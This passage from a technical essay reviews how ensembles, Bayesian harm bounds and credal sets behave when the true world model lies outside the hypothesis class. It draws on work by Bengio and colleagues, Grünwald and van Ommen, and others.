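Evaluators can introduce a similar bias by choosing test cases according to their outcome. When Gallant and Wilson sorted days by observed flow, the ratio in the highest tenth was 5.8, compared with 4.3 when they sorted by predicted flow. The networks underpredicted flow on many of the days with very high observed flow, so sorting by outcome selects days with large errors.

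### Larger classes have larger widths

An engineer who worries about realizability can enlarge the hypothesis class until it almost certainly contains the truth. The table shows the drawback of doing this with the drag data. The model in each row has one more power of $v$ than the model in the row before, with a flat prior on every coefficient and the same 300 measurements between 0 and 1.

| Highest power of $v$ | Contains the true law $v^2$? | Posterior standard deviation at $v=1$ | Posterior standard deviation at $v=3$ |
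|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 2 | yes | 0.016 | 0.35 |
| 3 | yes | 0.022 | 3.7 |
| 4 | yes | 0.028 | 38 |
| 5 | yes | 0.034 | 390 |

As powers are added, the uncertainty grows slowly at the edge of the data, but at $v=3$ each extra power multiplies it by ten or more. The class with powers up to five contains the true law, and its posterior represents the uncertainty accurately, but a standard deviation of 390 is useless when the true drag is 9. If the class contained every continuous function, the width at $v=3$ would be infinite.

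Neural networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but are wrong elsewhere, but training does not search for them. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, argue that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts with the input features that correlate most strongly with the target. Separate training runs therefore tend to produce models that rely on the same features. In one of their examples, a model could fit the training data well and still assign a test point away from that data to a particular class. Neither an ensemble nor dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, found such a model.

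The problem may get worse as networks get larger. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) argue that larger networks are less sensitive to their random starting weights, one of the few sources of variety in an ordinary ensemble. They cite a result by Geiger and colleagues that the test error of an ensemble approaches that of a single network as the number of parameters goes to infinity. So enlarging the class can increase the width while reducing the spread.

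The wild functions could arguably be ignored, since no real vehicle has a drag that swings by hundreds of units between $v=1$ and $v=3$. If training favours smooth functions and the true dynamics are smooth, the narrow spread may often be about right. But this argument requires the truth to lie in the much smaller class of functions that training tends to return, and nobody has written that class down. It no longer helps that the full class easily satisfies realizability.

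### Methods that seek disagreement

Researchers have tried to make ensembles cover more of the confidence set by giving each member its own random prior, training the members to differ from one another, or searching directly for a model that disagrees.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that resampling the data can fail to make members disagree. If every reward in the data is zero, every resampled dataset also contains only zeros, and all the members may predict zero everywhere. They therefore give each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes. The member predicts $f_k(x)+p_k(x)$, and training adjusts only $f_k$ so that the sum fits a noisy or resampled copy of the data. With enough capacity and training, the members agree at the recorded inputs, but the different $p_k$ can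 keep their predictions different elsewhere.

For linear models with normally distributed noise and priors, Osband and colleagues prove that each member trained with suitable noise and regularization is an exact draw from the posterior, as the ideal case requires. The polynomial drag models qualify if their coefficients have such a prior, because their predictions are linear in the coefficients. The proof does not apply to neural networks, where the spread away from the data depends on the scale the user chooses for the random networks. Exact posterior inference over network weights remains intractable, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026).

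D'Angelo and Fortuin make the members repel each other during training. Each step moves a member's weights $\mathbf w_i$ towards a better fit and away from the weights of the other members:

$$\mathbf w_i\leftarrow\mathbf w_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla_{\mathbf w_i}\log p(\mathbf w_i\mid\mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\mathbf w_i}k(\mathbf w_i,\mathbf w_j)}{\sum_j k(\mathbf w_i,\mathbf w_j)}\right).$$

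Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $p(\mathbf w_i\mid\mathcal D)$ is the posterior density given the data $\mathcal D$, and $k$ is a function that is large when two members have similar weights. They show that this procedure approximates a flow towards the true posterior and converges as the number of members goes to infinity. The result gives no error bound for five or ten members.

Different weights can also encode the same function, so members may be far apart in weight space and still make identical predictions. On a one-dimensional regression problem, repulsion between weights failed to show the uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data, while repulsion between predictions came close to a gold-standard sample from the posterior. But the prediction-based method compares members only on batches of training inputs, so it does not directly require them to disagree elsewhere. *Function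 Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes later methods that apply the repulsion to internal features or to the gradients of the predictions.

The measured gains from repulsion on images are modest. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured the ratio of disagreement on foreign images to disagreement on ordinary test images. It was 1.67 for a standard ensemble and at most 1.75 with repulsion between predictions. The standard ensemble did best when they used the entropy of the averaged prediction to detect foreign images. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) applies repulsion to networks that predict future reward, in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. It claims that optimizing the repulsive loss can obtain the true posterior, but the argument uses the same kind of flow,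 which a finite ensemble only approximates. Even with exact posterior draws, the truth would fall outside the ensemble's range with probability $2/(M+1)$.

Schweighofer and colleagues aim at the extremes directly. For a given query $x$, their method, QUAM, looks for the model $g$ whose prediction differs most from that of the model in use, among models that are almost as probable given the data:

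$$\max_g\ D\big(\hat f(x),g(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\log p(\hat f\mid\mathcal D)-\log p(g\mid\mathcal D)\le\gamma.$$

If $D$ is the distance between predictions, this maximum is a version of the width, measured from $\hat f$. If the true dynamics satisfy the constraint, the error of $\hat f$ at $x$ cannot exceed this maximum.

On a small two-dimensional problem, QUAM matched a gold-standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty more closely than an ensemble did, especially far from the boundary between the classes. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty separates ordinary photographs from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of unfamiliar images, QUAM scored 0.75 and an ensemble of different-sized networks scored 0.71. On a set of misleading natural images, both scored 0.87. Ensembles whose members shared everything except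 the last layer did worst, scoring 0.56 and 0.69. These tests concern image classification and measure how well the uncertainty ranks cases, so they do not show that it bounds the error.

QUAM has to repeat its search for every query, which would take a lot of computation for a planner that visits thousands of states. The search is also not exhaustive. Schweighofer and colleagues found that repeated searches tended to return similar models, so they ran one search for each possible image class. Each search ended in a local optimum. For the large image datasets, they varied only the last layer of the network. The maximum has an exact formula in the polynomial drag models. For a neural network, a search that stops at a local optimum gives only a lower bound on it, but a safety proof needs an upper bound.

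## The Bayesian version: positive prior probability for the truth

The width of a confidence set depends only on its two most extreme models, however improbable they are. A Bayesian also has a probability for each model, and can use it to decide which extreme predictions a safety proof may ignore. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to derive an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm. Its theorems require the prior to give the true dynamics a positive probability, which is the Bayesian form of realizability.

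The motivating example for the bound is a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are ten members, and the correct one forecasts harm with probability 0.9 while the other nine give it probability 0. The average forecast is then 0.09, which is far too low. The highest forecast can never be lower than the correct member's, so it is a valid upper bound on the probability of harm. But a large enough committee will include someone who predicts disaster from any action, so the bound is useful only with a rule that excludes implausible members and keeps the correct one.

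### Independent data

A theory $\tau$ is a world model that assigns a probability $P_\tau(D)$ to any data $D$, and a probability of harm $h_\tau(x)$ to any context $x$, such as a state and a proposed action. The set of theories must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The posterior probability $P(\tau\mid D)$ is proportional to the prior $P(\tau)$ times $P_\tau(D)$. The true theory is $\tau^*$.

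If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories make identical predictions, then a theorem by Doob implies that the posterior probability of $\tau^*$ tends to 1. From some point on, $\tau^*$ is more probable than any other theory. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Then

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\ \ge\ P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x).$$

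The left inequality holds because $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior probability, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ maximizes the product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives $h_{\tau^*}(x)\le h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$, so the cautious theory's forecast is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

The theorem guarantees that this happens after some finite number of observations, but it does not give the number. It also does not cover a robot that acts on what it has learned, because the robot's choices change which states it observes next.

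### An agent that acts on what it learns

For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its prior probability. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of $\tau^*$ after $t$ observations, so that $p_0$ is its prior, and let $\bar P(z)$ be the average of all the theories' predictions for the next observation $z$, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bayes' rule gives $p_{t+1}=p_t\,P_{\tau^*}(z)/\bar P(z)$. Since $z$ occurs with probability $P_{\tau^*}(z)$, the expected value of $1/p_{t+1}$ is

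$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{p_t\,P_{\tau^*}(z)}\ \le\ \frac1{p_t}\sum_z\bar P(z)=\frac1{p_t}.$$

The two factors $P_{\tau^*}(z)$ cancel because the theory that generates the data is also in the class. The proof uses realizability at this step.

So $1/p_t$ never rises in expectation. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

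$$p_t\ge\delta\,p_0\quad\text{at all times }t,\text{ with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The next step is to build a set of credible theories. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its own probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The combined probability is never more than 1, so every theory with a posterior probability of at least $\alpha$ stays in. If $\alpha<\delta p_0$, the true theory therefore stays in this set $C_\alpha$ at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$, and then

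$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\le\max_{\tau\in C_\alpha}h_\tau(x)\quad\text{for every context }x.$$

The bound holds for all contexts and all times at once, so, like the width, it still holds when an optimizer picks the context.

Taking the maximum also protects against theories that cannot be distinguished using the data. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory of when harm occurs and another of when a sensor records it. Both predict the same observations while the sensor works, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay in the credible set until the sensor first fails approaches 1. An agent could then avoid tampering with the sensor, provided that tampering is harmful under the theory of real harm.

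### The threshold depends on an unknown prior probability

Setting $\alpha$ requires knowing $p_0$, the prior probability of the true theory. This is easy with 1,024 equally likely theories, because $p_0$ is $1/1024$ whichever one is true. If $\delta=0.05$, then $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. A theory can then drop out only after its posterior probability has fallen below a twentieth of its prior.

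When the theories have unequal priors, $p_0$ depends on which of them is true, and nobody knows that. If $\alpha$ is too large, the set may drop the true theory without warning. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the set grows and the bound rises towards the highest harm that any theory predicts. An alternative bound avoids $\alpha$ by dividing the largest product of posterior probability and harm by $\delta p_0$. But in this example that means multiplying by 20,480, which can easily put the bound on the probability of harm far above 1.

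For a neural network, the prior probability of the truth is tiny at best. If the weights can be any real numbers and the prior is a smooth density, each setting of the weights has probability zero, so $p_0$ is zero even if the class contains the truth. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the class finite, but a million 32-bit weights have $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Many of these settings encode nearly the same function, which helps, but nobody has counted how many encode the true dynamics.

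Realizability is therefore a matter of degree for a Bayesian, whereas a worst-case bound requires only that the truth belong to the class. If a guarantee fails with probability $\eta$ on average over truths drawn from the prior, its failure probability for a particular truth with prior probability $p_0$ can be as high as $\eta/p_0$, because that truth has only weight $p_0$ in the average.

A 2021 forum discussion considers the consequences of a small $p_0$. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents a Bayesian program that imitates a human and asks the human for help when plausible models of that human disagree. The setting is realizable if the true model of the human has positive prior weight. One commenter guessed that this weight is probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ and described a difficult case with $N$ models and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models predict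 the same catastrophic action and only the true model disagrees. On every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. The program faces the same split every time, one model against all the others, so it has to ask for help $N$ times, a number proportional to $1/p_0$.

One of the post's authors agreed that the guarantee can't do better than this, but called the case "pretty preposterous" in practice. Most models that start with more weight than the truth would soon make a wrong prediction and drop out, leaving mainly those that predict well until an error does the most damage. Another participant sketched an algorithm for deterministic humans that needs roughly $\log(1/m)+m/q$ requests for help if these harmful models have a total prior weight of at most $m$ and the true model has at least $q$. The first commenter then gave significant probability to $m/q$ being $2^{100}$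 or more.

A small prior on the true theory is much less of a problem for ordinary Bayesian prediction than for the harm bound, which requires the true theory to stay above the threshold on its own. The averaged prediction assigns the data a probability of at least $p_0P_{\tau^*}(D)$, so its total loss, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, exceeds the true theory's loss by at most $\log(1/p_0)$. A prior of $2^{-100}$ adds at most 100 bits of loss over the whole life of the system.

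### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had ten binary features. A hidden binary vector determined which features counted towards the reward, which also included normally distributed noise with variance 1. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms were often dangerous.

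The agent started with equal probabilities for all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors and updated them after every reward. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a tolerance $C$. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and compared several ways of estimating the probability of harm.

| Estimate of harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths at small $C$, many at $C=0.1$ |
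| Average over the posterior | No deaths at small $C$, frequent deaths at larger $C$ |
| Maximum over the credible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | The guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent |
| Maximum over the credible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | The guardrail blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were low |
| Cautious theory from the independent-data theorem | About as conservative as the credible set with a low $\alpha$ |

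The deaths under the true theory come from repeated risk, since 25 actions with a 10% chance of death each would kill the agent in about 93% of episodes. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the credible set performed much like the posterior average, and sometimes had both lower reward and more deaths. The guarantee therefore applied only at settings that greatly reduced reward.

In a further test, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the maximum over the credible set was at least as large as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1-1024\alpha$, which is negative, and so uninformative, once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the measured frequency was far above this bound. But for actions that were harmful half of the time, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The overestimates came mostly from safer actions,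 where a mistake matters less.

In every episode, the hidden vector was one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, and the agent had the correct formula for the rewards and their noise, so the truth was in the class by construction. The experiment measures how much caution reduces the agent's performance under realizability, and it gives no evidence about what happens when the truth is outside the class.

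### Concentration on the nearest model

Suppose now that no theory in the class is true. If the data are independent draws from a distribution $P_0$, the posterior usually concentrates on the theory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P_0$,

$$K(P_0,\tau)=\mathbb E_{P_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P_0(Z)}{P_\tau(Z)}\right],$$

which is the average extra loss from predicting with $\tau$ instead of $P_0$. By the law of large numbers, the log odds between two theories grow in proportion to the number of observations $n$:

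$$\frac1n\log\frac{P(\tau_1\mid D)}{P(\tau_2\mid D)}\ \to\ K(P_0,\tau_2)-K(P_0,\tau_1).$$

If $\tau_1$ is even slightly nearer to the truth, it eventually takes nearly all the probability from $\tau_2$.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace the study of this behaviour back to Berk (1966). In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general version for large classes, which requires the prior to put enough probability near the nearest model and limits how complex the class can be. Ramamoorthi and colleagues show that such conditions matter with an example in which the posterior fails to concentrate even though the nearest model lies in the support of the prior and the prior gives positive probability to the models with nearly the smallest divergence.

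Concentrating on the nearest model can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits an unknown curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. A world model with a similarly wrong noise distribution would still predict the average next state correctly.

But Kullback–Leibler divergence gives little weight to rare events, however harmful they are. Suppose an accident happens in 0.1% of observations. Theory A is correct except that it puts the accident rate at 0.01%. Theory B has the right accident rate, but its prediction of an unrelated temperature is off by 0.06 standard deviations. The divergence from the truth is about 0.0014 for A and 0.0018 for B, so A is nearer by this measure. After a million observations, the posterior will almost certainly be concentrated on A, even though A understates the accident rate tenfold.

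### Why credible sets lose coverage

A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and regular, a large sample makes it contain the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews why this coverage fails under misspecification. Let $D$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best parameter and $V$ the variance of its slope there, both per observation. With $n$ independent observations, the posterior variance is about $D^{-1}/n$. The best-fitting parameter varies from one sample to the next with variance

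$$\frac{D^{-1}VD^{-1}}{n},$$

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, then $D=V$ and the two variances agree. Otherwise they can differ at every sample size.

For example, suppose an engineer estimates an average from measurements, assuming the noise has standard deviation 1 when it is really 2. Then $D=1$ and $V=4$. The posterior is half as wide as it should be, and the 95% interval contains the right value only 67% of the time, no matter how many measurements the engineer takes.

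Replacing the posterior variance with the sandwich covariance fixes this fault, but the corrected interval covers the best parameter in the class. Wherever that parameter predicts wrongly, coverage of the true value still falls to zero as data accumulate. This happened with the drag model even though its noise level was exactly right.

### When the posterior does not settle

Bengio and colleagues give a simple case in which the posterior never converges. The true coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, which give heads a probability of $p$ and $1-p$. Take $p=0.9$, so that both theories are off by 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After a thousand tosses, either heads or tails typically leads by about 25, so the odds are around $9^{25}$ to one. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on one theory,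 but it will switch to the other and back infinitely often. Ensemble members drawn from the posterior at a given moment would almost always agree with each other.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure that is harder to dismiss, because the class contains a unique nearest model with the right average predictions. In their simplest experiment, a fair coin decides how each data point is generated. On heads, the input $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output is noise centered on zero. On tails, both input and output are zero. The correct average output is therefore zero everywhere. The class consists of polynomials with a constant noise level. The simplest polynomial, a constant, gives the correct average and has substantial prior probability.

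The posterior nevertheless moved to increasingly complicated polynomials as the sample grew, and its predictions were poor. With 100 data points and polynomials up to degree 50, it fitted wiggles that the correct curve does not have. The points at zero cause the problem even though they lie exactly on the correct curve, because they make the noise level depend on the input, while the model assumes constant noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same method only on the other points, it performed very well.

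This happens because a mixture that averages many wrong polynomials can give the data a higher probability than the single nearest model does, so Bayes' rule favors the mixture. The mixture predicts the whole distribution of outcomes better but the average outcome worse. In a related experiment with a single model of fixed size, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would.

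Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 so that each observation counts for less. It chooses $\eta$ by how well the posterior predicts successive data points. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, which largely removed the problem. They demonstrate the failure by simulation and leave open how often it occurs in real data. The simulations show that a wrong noise model can mislead a Bayesian even when the model class contains the correct average dynamics.

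### What remains of the harm bound

When the truth is outside the class, Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result still holds for independent data if the theories with the smallest divergence take the place of the true theory. If there is a single nearest theory $\tau^\circ$ and the posterior concentrates on it, the earlier argument gives

$$h_{\tau^\circ}(x)\le h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

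The cautious forecast now bounds the harm that the nearest theory predicts. It says nothing directly about the true probability of harm.

The argument for the credible set needs an extra condition. Let $q_t$ be the posterior probability of $\tau^\circ$. With independent data from $P_0$, the expected value of $1/q_{t+1}$ is

$$\frac1{q_t}\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\;\mathbb E_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{P_\tau(Z)}{P_{\tau^\circ}(Z)}\right].$$

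The probabilities no longer cancel, but the nearest theory is still protected if each expectation in the sum is at most 1. Bochkina's review lists a condition of the same form for the posterior to concentrate on the nearest model, and reports that this condition can fail when the class does not contain mixtures of its members. For the two coin theories, the expectation is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac19+9\right)\approx4.6$, so even the weaker bound does not apply.

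A small calculation shows how far the bound can fall short. Four theories have equal prior probability, and each assigns a machine a constant failure rate across all loads, of 1%, 2%, 5% or 30%. The machine actually fails in 1% of runs at low load, 3% at medium load and 30% at high load. The records contain 1,000 runs, half at low and half at medium load, with 20 failures. The posterior probability is about 98% for the 2% theory and 2% for the 1% theory. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha$ just below $0.05/4$, the credible set contains only these two. The bound at high load is therefore 2%, while the true failure rate is 30%. If the class had contained the true load-dependent theory, that theory would almost certainly have stayed in the set and raised the bound to at least 30%.

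*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the harm bound, says the guarantee has "no graceful degradation" if realizability fails. This is true of the theorem as stated, but slightly too strong for independent data. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under $P_0$ and under a theory with divergence $\kappa$ differ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. So if we knew $\kappa$ for the nearest theory, we could add $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ to the bound.

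The allowance is often too large to be useful. For theory A above, with $\kappa=0.0014$, it is 2.6 percentage points, or 26 times the true accident rate. This allowance is for events across the recorded mix of situations. If only a fraction $q$ of the records come from a given context, the allowance for harm in that context grows to $\sqrt{\kappa/2}/q$. For a context that never occurs in the records, such as the machine at high load, there is no limit.

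### Partial theories

Bengio and colleagues list the problem among their open questions and suggest a way around it. A theory that explains all the data would be too large to work with, so they propose deriving bounds from partial explanations. They add that such bounds might remove the need for positive prior weight on a single model that gets everything right. In the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio compares partial explanations to the cautious "stories" people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision.

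This would make the assumption easier to satisfy, because a partial theory of whether a robot arm can hit a person does not have to predict the weather. But the proposal includes no theorem of this kind, and the partial theories would still have to cover every way the harm can occur. In the machine example, a partial theory of failures that leaves out the load would still give the wrong answer.

### Posteriors that keep their spread

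McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the way the posterior learns from data. An ordinary posterior can be written as the set of weights $Q(\tau)$ that minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log P_\tau(z_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{n},$$

where the KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from the prior. As $n$ grows, this term fades, and the best choice is to put all the weight on the theory with the lowest average loss. With the logarithmic measure of loss, the predictively oriented posterior instead minimizes

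$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(\sum_\tau Q(\tau)P_\tau(z_i)\Big)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{n}.$$

The logarithm now applies to the averaged prediction, so the method scores the theories jointly. For the fair coin, it gives each of the two theories half the weight in the long run, because their average then predicts heads with probability 0.5. An ordinary posterior does not tend toward equal weights.

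McLatchie and colleagues prove under regularity conditions that the average prediction approaches the best mixture of models at a rate of about $\log(n)/\sqrt n$. If one model in the class is true, the new posterior concentrates on it, much as an ordinary posterior would. If a mixture predicts better than any single model, the new posterior keeps some spread even with unlimited data. They tested this on a regression problem in which one coefficient is randomly +2 or −2 for each observation. Least squares would estimate that coefficient as close to zero, which is wrong for every observation, while the new posterior can represent both values.

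The remaining spread is a useful warning that no single model explains the data. It also gives well-calibrated predictions if some mixture of the models equals the true distribution, so that in large samples, regions with 95% posterior probability contain about 95% of new outcomes. McLatchie and colleagues state that this calibration generally fails when no mixture recovers the truth, although in their experiments coverage was approximately right when the best mixture came close.

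However, the spread does not bound the error. If the two coin theories give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.9 and the coin is fair, every mixture predicts at least 0.6. The best mixture puts all the weight on 0.6, so the spread goes to zero while the error stays at 0.1. McLatchie and colleagues call a class trivially misspecified when mixing brings no improvement over the best single model, but the error of such a class can still be of any size. The harm bound also does not apply to this method, because the proof of the bound relies on updating by Bayes' rule.

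The calibration result also applies to new outcomes from the same distribution as the data. In the machine example, the method learns weights that give an average failure rate of 2%, because that fits the low and medium loads best. It then predicts the same 2% at high load. Any weights on the four theories that give an average of 2% have a standard deviation of at most 5.3 percentage points, less than a fifth of the 28-point error.

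## The credal-set version: sets of distributions in place of single models

A Bayesian posterior gives every theory a weight, and when no theory is true, nearly all the weight can end up on one that badly understates harm. A credal set has no weights. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. (A credible set, despite the similar name, holds the theories that one posterior makes most probable, so it still depends on a prior.)

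### Lower and upper probabilities of harm

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define the lower and upper probability of an event $A$ as the smallest and largest probability that any distribution in the credal set $\mathcal Q$ gives it:

$$\underline P(A)=\min_{P\in\mathcal Q}P(A),\qquad \overline P(A)=\max_{P\in\mathcal Q}P(A)=1-\underline P(\text{not }A).$$

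With harm as the event, the credal set yields the interval from $\underline P(\text{harm})$ to $\overline P(\text{harm})$. A safety proof needs the upper end.

An interval of probabilities can express ignorance that a single probability cannot. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet with a \$100 prize when it is on the unknown urn, whichever colour they choose. No single probability explains this, because the values of betting on red and on black would add up to \$100 for each urn, so they couldn't both be lower for the unknown urn. But suppose the probability of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and people value a bet by its worst case. Then each bet on that urn is worth \$40,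 and each bet on the known urn is worth \$50. The general rule, called maximin, is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution. Validity replaces realizability as the condition for the bound. If the set is valid, the true probability of harm is one of the values $\overline P$ maximizes over, so it cannot exceed $\overline P(\text{harm})$. The argument requires no prior, but the set must be valid at every state and action that the safety proof uses.

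Validity is easier to satisfy than realizability because the set includes mixtures. In the fair coin example, the two theories give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither is true, but the credal set they span contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, including the correct 0.5.

### The convex hull of an ensemble

Engineers usually build a credal set from models they have already trained. The convex hull of an ensemble is the set of all weighted averages of its members' predicted distributions. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes a procedure for an ensemble of ten models. The procedure averages their predictions, optionally discards the models furthest from that average, and uses the convex hull of the rest as the credal set.

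Suppose an ensemble has two members that assign probabilities of 2% and 5% to harm. A mixture with weight $w$ on the more pessimistic member gives $2\%+3\%\times w$, so the hull is the interval from 2% to 5%. If the true probability is 20%, it lies outside the hull, and the upper bound is only a quarter of the true value.

Adding mixtures of the ensemble members cannot widen the bounds. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that an event's probability changes linearly with the mixture weights, so its highest and lowest values always occur at individual members. The convex hull's upper probability of harm is therefore the highest forecast in the ensemble. Even if ten members and the truth are independent draws from a correct posterior, the true probability of harm exceeds all ten forecasts one time in eleven. Discarding outlying members can only lower this upper bound further,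 and the member that forecasts disaster is often the outlier. *probly* keeps all ten members in its experiments.

With more than two possible outcomes, the hull can miss the true distribution and still correctly bound the probability of harm. Suppose the members' probabilities for no incident, a near miss and harm are (90%, 8%, 2%) and (80%, 15%, 5%), and the true probabilities are (75%, 22%, 3%). The 3% probability of harm is within the members' range, but the 22% probability of a near miss is well above their 15% maximum. The hull of ten members has at most nine dimensions, while the set of all distributions over a hundred possible next states has 99. Exact validity is therefore close to impossible for a detailed world model, and a more realistic goal is correct intervals for a few events that matter.

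*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) measures how often such a set is valid by checking whether the true distribution is a weighted average of the members. This check works only on data whose true distribution is known. One of the paper's comparison methods varies the prior from member to member, with prior means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 0.1 and 2. The members then differ in more than their random starting weights, but the upper probability of the hull is still the highest forecast among them.

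### Sets that widen where data are scarce

One can define the set by a plausibility test instead of collecting whatever models training returns. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) start from the relative likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data divided by the probability the best-fitting model gives it. They keep a model if this ratio is at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ only the best fit remains, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the set grows to include every distribution the class can produce.

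By Wilks's theorem, the surviving models form an approximate confidence region for the true model, but only if the class contains one. In the fair-coin example, a long run of tosses usually excludes one of the two theories at any practical $\alpha$, and the correct probability of 0.5 then lies outside the set.

Because a search over all networks is infeasible, Löhr and colleagues apply the test separately at each input $x$. Every distribution over outcomes is now a candidate, so the true one is always among them before the data rule anything out. The method counts the training records near $x$, with closer records counting for more. Let $n(x)$ be this weighted count and $\hat p$ the outcome frequencies among the nearby records. The credal set then contains every distribution $p$ with

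$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n(x)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 2% of the nearby records ended in harm and $\alpha=0.05$. The upper probability of harm is 3.3% if $n(x)=1{,}000$, 32% if $n(x)=10$, and 96% if $n(x)=1$. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this interval has to widen as the nearby evidence runs out.

The remaining assumption is about which inputs count as near each other. Löhr and colleagues measure distance between the internal codes that a trained network assigns to its inputs. The machine in the earlier example has failure records at low and medium load, and fails in 30% of runs at high load. If the network gives high load a code far from the others, the upper bound there rises towards 1. But if the network learned to ignore load, all thousand records would count as evidence about high load, and the bound would return to about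 3%. Löhr and colleagues report that their method reliably avoids catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning, with little loss in average performance. These results concern decisions and do not show that the intervals contain the true value at every input.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed

Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present infra-Bayesianism as a solution to non-realizability. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls non-realizable environments the most realistic setting, given the computational complexity of the real world. Realizability can fail even in a small world with another learner in it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume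 that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false.

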